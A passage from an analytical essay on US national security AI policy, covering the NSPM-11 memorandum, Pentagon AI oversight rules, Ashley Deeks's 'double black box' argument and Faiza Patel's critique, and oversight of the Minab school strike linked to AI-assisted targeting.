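The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons without waiting for the update. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo calls for the command to start operating by October 1, 2027. The officials in charge plan to consult Congress on its powers by December 31, but they wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not pass legislation.

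The status of the other work is harder to establish, because NSPM-11 lets officials keep much of it out of public view. The annex is classified, and agencies can change their buying processes internally. The test methods go to the White House for review and are then published only "where appropriate". Officials may have met deadlines without announcing it, but outsiders cannot tell which high-impact checks, if any, now apply to intelligence agencies. By contrast, anyone could read the Framework on the day it took effect.

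One set of new Pentagon rules is public, though it is separate from NSPM-11. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that an instruction on software took effect on September 8. A human must approve any AI-written change to functions critical to security or safety. Pentagon organizations must set risk requirements for each AI-enabled capability, verify its performance before deployment and keep monitoring it. They should also use tools that detect "unintended bias". These duties resemble several of the Framework's checks. But the instruction is about software and binds only the Pentagon, and Harper describes no bans on particular uses and no public reports.

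Rules like these need staff to apply them. As of February 2026, the Pentagon office responsible since 2022 for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The shortage predates NSPM-11, so the office was not fully supporting the Framework even while the Framework was in force.

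### The unpublished rules for frontier models

In NSPM-11, Trump assigned the test methods to the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence. He did not address the memorandum to the commerce secretary, whose department had housed Biden's AI Safety Institute. The methods are for testing systems that agencies use, not for checking whether a new commercial model could help someone build a biological weapon.

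Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days before NSPM-11, deals with the newest commercial models. Crowell & Moring call the result a "voluntary regulatory regime", while Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare on October 13. The public could not easily judge which description was more accurate because the administration had not released the framework that set out the details. Conner listed basic unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

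Gavoor's question about a regulator without a statute applies more strongly to this system than it did to the AI Safety Institute, because it may work as a license and its terms are not public. A company outside the arrangement cannot prepare to meet those terms, and Congress and the public cannot judge whether the tests address the right dangers.

### How Gavoor's predictions held up

Gavoor was right that much of the 2024 policy would survive a change of president. Trump kept the aims of leading in AI, using it widely in government and protecting it from theft. NSPM-11 also offers companies help against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a copy of a model on the model's answers. Gavoor hoped for bipartisan support for easier visas, but NSPM-11 does not include them. To attract talent, it provides for special pay, faster hiring and a reserve of outside experts.

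He was also right that procurement mattered more than people realized. Procurement is the clearest case of a 2024 priority that grew stronger, and it became the government's main tool for disciplining AI companies. Trump responded to the risk of lock-in by requiring "multiple vendors".

Gavoor was less accurate on timing. Trump did revoke Executive Order 14110 on his first day, but NSM-25 lasted more than 15 months beyond the two weeks that Gavoor had told listeners to watch. Gavoor also said the AI Safety Institute might survive or be abolished, a forecast too open to score. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

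Gavoor expected the main political conflict to be over civil rights. The White House did attack NSM-25's "ideological mandates", but the larger fight was over the limits a company placed on its own product.

### Did the old rules slow adoption?

The White House's *Fact Sheet* argues that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption" and fostered dangerous dependence on single vendors. Neither the fact sheet nor NSPM-11 names a project that the old rules delayed. Hegseth launched GenAI.mil while the Framework was in force, and in May 2026, a month before the Framework was rescinded, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. The Framework did not prevent fast adoption, though adoption might have been even faster without it. It is also possible that the Pentagon moved quickly because it paid the Framework little attention.

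The complaint about single vendors has more substance, as Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic's cooperation suggests. But NSM-25 is an unlikely cause, since it called for wider competition. Small Wars Journal's staff blamed classification and slow purchasing for the gap between the models available to the public and those available to soldiers. Removing checks on high-impact uses does little to address either.

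Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the new directive (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush was leaving Americans exposed.

The most useful assessments came from two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is adjusting to dependence on technology it did not build and cannot replicate. On that view, contract terms and in-house testing are sensible ways to gain some leverage over suppliers. Nguyen calls the new standard for AI systems "precise". That is generous, since NSPM-11 defines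 reliability only as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". But Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and that NSPM-11 leaves open who decides what counts as lawful surveillance.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, found "more continuity than change". That fairly describes the aims, since both presidents wanted faster adoption with humans responsible for the results. It fits the safeguards poorly, because the Framework specified in detail what responsibility required of agencies and NSPM-11 mostly does not. Horowitz's main doubt is about trust, because a system that relies on commanders and agency heads to police themselves works only if they respect outside checks. He thinks the White House has spent 18 months acting as though executive power had no limits.

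Nguyen wants Congress to write the main protections into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules once they exist. A Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress enacts such rules, a later president could not withdraw them with a memorandum.

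## Who can oversee AI that is used in secret?

Even with a law in place, someone must be able to tell whether agencies obey it. That is difficult when agencies work in secret and use software whose conclusions they cannot trace. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, calls this combination the "double black box". Several kinds of overseer can examine parts of what agencies do, but those who can see the most often have the least power to force a change.

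### What agencies have disclosed

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, uses computer vision in its Project Maven to find possible targets in satellite images, video and radar. In 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Whitworth, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The casualty-monitoring group Airwars recounted this in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

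Staff can plan strikes with Maven's results in the Maven Smart System, a program built by the software company Palantir. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, about ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Other uses affect Americans more directly. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center noted in Lawfare's *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025) that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security run social media monitoring and facial recognition programs. Deeks lists the CIA and the National Security Agency among the adopters of AI in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, but describes no specific tool at either agency.

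### Deeks's argument

Deeks explained her argument in *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a Lawfare podcast about her book of the same name. Her interviewer, Alan Rozenshtein, has since joined Anthropic.

The first box is the secrecy around intelligence and military technology, which governments hide from adversaries and therefore from their own citizens too. Even inside government, most officials are allowed to see only what their work requires. A Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets, for example, cannot look into an unrelated counterterrorism program.

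The second box is the AI. A neural network learns by adjusting a vast number of internal values, and no single value shows why it classified one building as a barracks and another as a warehouse. Any explanation the system offers may be made up. Deeks, who is not a computer scientist, believes that making a system easier to explain tends to make it less effective. She thinks many of her concerns would remain even if researchers made AI easier to interpret.

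Deeks judges the secret use of AI by four "public law values": legality, competence, accountability and the duty to justify decisions. She chose these mostly procedural values because people who disagree about whether the government should build a certain tool may still agree on how it should decide.

The first problem is ensuring that the government's use of AI is legal. In *Losing public law values*, a book excerpt from the Miller Center, Deeks explains that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data a contractor used to train a model, so they may be unable to tell whether someone collected it without a required warrant. Officials have made similar mistakes without AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how surveillance tools worked and misinformed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews intelligence surveillance in secret.

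Secrecy also leaves fewer people to catch a bad decision, and they may not understand the software. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group created by Congress, interviewed officials who admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Airwars reported that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where weather abruptly changes the landscape. An official who does not know this may trust a detection too much.

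Officials have always been able to refuse to justify a decision because the reasons were classified, but with AI they may not know the reasons themselves. Blame is also harder to assign, because an error could come from the agency, the contractor, the training data or the operator. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability".

Rozenshtein objected that people are black boxes too, and often give false reasons for their decisions without realizing it. Deeks replied that Congress can keep questioning a cabinet secretary until the answers make sense, which is harder to do with a machine. One advantage of software is that an examiner can run it on thousands of test cases and count the errors. But secrecy denies most outsiders access to the software, which makes it much harder for them to understand how it behaves.

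### What each overseer can see and compel

Congress has the most power. It can pass laws, cut funding, subpoena witnesses and hold up nominations. In the 1970s the Senate's Church Committee exposed abuses by intelligence agencies, and Congress responded with laws such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But congressional committees rely on the executive branch for information and have few technical staff. Members may not know that AI contributed to a failed operation, and so may not know what to investigate.

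Deeks suggests that congressional committees should regularly ask officials to explain a system's outputs, because officials who expect the question will want systems they can explain. Congress could also stop funding an unreliable tool until it improves, which would require knowing the tool's error rate but not how the model works. When Rozenshtein pointed out that such measures mainly address secrecy, Deeks conceded that they would "probably not directly" open the AI black box. She also accepted that Congress may choose not to act, because both parties agree on competing with China.

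Courts can order the government to produce evidence or stop an unlawful program, but someone must first bring a case, and people rarely learn that a secret program has harmed them. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. The surveillance court is better placed because the government must get its approval, and Deeks expects its judges to ask questions when AI has helped establish probable cause. Lawsuits can also reveal facts by accident. A government legal brief disclosed that the Pentagon was using Elon Musk's Grok model in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

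Executive branch lawyers can see classified plans before an operation begins and can advise against them. They cannot make an agency consult them early, and Deeks suspects they often learn about a tool only after the agency has bought it. Early advice would not solve everything, because programmers must make many choices when they turn law into code. Deeks described an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that enforced a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, even though a speed limit leaves far less to judgment than the laws of war do.

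Rozenshtein suggested that a lawyer might still prefer a well-trained model to a human targeter, much as self-driving cars can be safer than human drivers. Deeks found it reasonable to think that AI might one day cause fewer civilian deaths, since it does not get tired or see its friends die. But she doubted anyone could yet be confident that an autonomous weapon would comply with the law.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can demand their agency's records, subpoena documents and report to Congress. They can recommend changes but not order them. The defense secretary can block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must give Congress the reasons. To examine AI, inspectors general need specialists to test it as well as auditors to read files.

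Whistleblowers can report problems that no overseer knew to look for. Intelligence employees can lawfully take classified concerns to an inspector general or, if they follow set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees, but they cannot force either to act. AI makes problems harder to recognize because an analyst who sees one bad recommendation may not know whether it was a rare error or part of a pattern. Deeks also hopes that employees of AI companies will report abuses.

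AI companies know how they trained their models but may not know how an agency uses them, as Anthropic's experience with Claude showed. Allies can sometimes see American tools during joint operations and can withhold cooperation if they object, but this restrains the United States only when the ally is more cautious. In the Iran war, the United States' partner was Israel, which had used its own AI targeting systems in Gaza. Airwars reported that an Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target proposed by one of those systems.

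### Regulating AI like covert action

Deeks proposed her main remedy before NSM-25, in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks 2023), published in Lawfare. She called for a law modeled on the one for covert action, meaning operations in which the United States hides its role. Under the covert action law, the president must first find that an operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must also share the finding with selected members of Congress, generally before the operation starts.

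Deeks would apply similar steps to high-risk AI:

1. Congress defines which tools the law covers. Deeks suggests those that pose a significant risk of loss of life, or whose exposure could seriously damage US diplomatic or military relations.
2. The president signs an "AI Determination" before an agency uses such a tool. It describes the tool, names the agencies that may use it, and concludes that its use is necessary for national security, would be lawful and would do more good than harm.
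3. The president notifies certain congressional committees within a short period after signing.
4. The president keeps those committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures and changes in how agencies use the tool.

If this took too much of the president's time, cabinet officials could sign instead. Either way, Deeks expects the executive to set up a group of lawyers from several agencies to review each determination, as it has done for covert action.

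Under the proposal, a senior official would have to sign the decision, and agencies could not hide a tool from all of Congress. No one would have to explain how the model works. A president could sign a determination based on poor test results, so the committees would need to see the evidence behind it.

Deeks also recommends that Congress create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, or at least require regular reports, and that the executive review high-risk tools as earlier administrations reviewed targeted killings. She expects less from treaties because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has many civilian uses and is hard for inspectors to count. In another Lawfare paper, *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (Deeks 2023), she predicted that much of the near-term work on norms would happen within countries.

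### Where Patel disagrees

Patel accepts Deeks's central argument and shares her doubts about a treaty, but notes that international norms often take decades to form. Patel's main disagreement is over whether the existing overseers can do what Deeks asks of them.

The notification laws are designed for separate, identifiable actions, such as a covert operation or a deployment of troops. But a battlefield AI system may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions. Patel asks which of those decisions Congress should hear about, whether members would need to see training data or simulations, and whether they and their staff could understand the material.

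Deeks's 2023 article offers a partial answer. The president would approve each tool rather than each use of it, and would then keep the committees informed about its ongoing use, including any significant failures and changes. The joint committee's staff could supply some of the missing expertise. But Deeks does not define a "significant" failure. An agency whose system produces thousands of targets would have to choose which errors to report, and it has an interest in reporting few.

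Patel also doubts that the surveillance court would demand a system's training data and error rates unless Congress required applicants to provide them. She wants the court to examine AI in the Section 702 program as well. That program targeted nearly 300,000 foreigners abroad in 2024 without individual court orders and collects their communications with Americans.

Patel thought AI companies were unlikely to restrain agencies they were eager to sell to. Anthropic's refusal seven months later was an exception, but the Pentagon's response gives other companies a reason not to do the same.

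Patel wants Congress to strengthen the privacy and civil liberties offices inside agencies by setting minimum staffing levels, giving them AI experts, and having them report directly to congressional committees. The ACLU complains that agencies police themselves. Patel's proposal would address this better than a presidential signature would, because these offices could monitor a tool after its approval. She also wanted agencies to publish summaries of the inventories that the Framework required, but Trump has since withdrawn the inventory requirement.

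Deeks still favored presidential approval in a March 2026 lecture, which Handrinos (2026) summarized in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*. Deeks expected Congress to keep taking small steps unless a major crisis prompted larger ones.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though other counts differ slightly. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved, but the administration has not publicly accepted responsibility.

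Reporters have pieced together much of what went wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's intelligence systems did not share information. The Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated records still labeled the school as a military target. Staff apparently did not check those records adequately against recent imagery from the NGA, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. The Pentagon's unreleased review also cites cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

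The role of AI in the Minab school strike is disputed. Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), but Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead.

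These accounts may be compatible. The record was wrong before any AI used it, but Maven could have turned it into a strike faster than people could check it. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though many teams worked at once. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures without creating them. If a slower process would have caught the mistake, AI contributed to the deaths even if the software worked as designed.

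The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. In October, Bloomberg reported that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. O'Connor reported that the findings were still unreleased on November 26.

This section applies ideas from Deeks's book and Patel's review to the Minab strike, which happened after both were published. Any overseer would first need the target file, a log of what Maven displayed or recommended, and a record of who reviewed the target and for how long. If Maven only passed on an old entry, those documents might settle the matter. If a model selected or ranked the school, investigators would also need the same software version and data to rerun it.

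| Overseer | What it would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Strike records, sworn testimony and technical staff | The majority must be willing to use subpoenas |
| Courts | A case that reaches the evidence, perhaps a suit for public records | Secrecy exemptions; few routes for foreign victims of combat to sue |
| Pentagon lawyers | The target file and the information reviewers saw | They may have cleared the target themselves |
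| Inspectors general | Maven's logs and a preserved copy of the software | The defense secretary can block the inquiry |
| Whistleblowers | Firsthand knowledge of the records and Maven's output | Few people are likely to have seen both |
| Companies | Permission to examine classified logs | An interest in clearing their own products |
| Allies | Shared records of the operation | The Pentagon decides what to share |

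Congress is in the best position to get these records. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and 46 Senate Democrats sent a similar request, Air Force Times reported. As the minority party, Democrats could not compel an answer. After the Republicans' defeats in November, Democrats will control the committees from January 2027 and will be able to issue subpoenas.

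However, the records may not exist. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said AI had helped identify targets for the wave of strikes. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death two years later, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part, then that the military had "no way of knowing". Airwars had read hundreds of military reviews of civilian casualties, and none examined the technology used to select the targets.

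Deeks's proposed law would help only partly in such a case. The president would have approved Maven as a tool, probably long before Minab, and the Pentagon could report the strike as an AI failure only if it knew AI had contributed. Officials might also argue that Maven is exempt because people approve its recommendations, but Deeks's test, which is whether there is a significant risk of loss of life, seems broad enough to cover it.

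Congress could fill this gap by requiring the Pentagon to log AI's part in every strike and preserve the software version it used. This would not require better ways to explain neural networks. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and therefore do not get them. Militaries may not ask for logs either, and Congress could make them a condition of Maven's funding.
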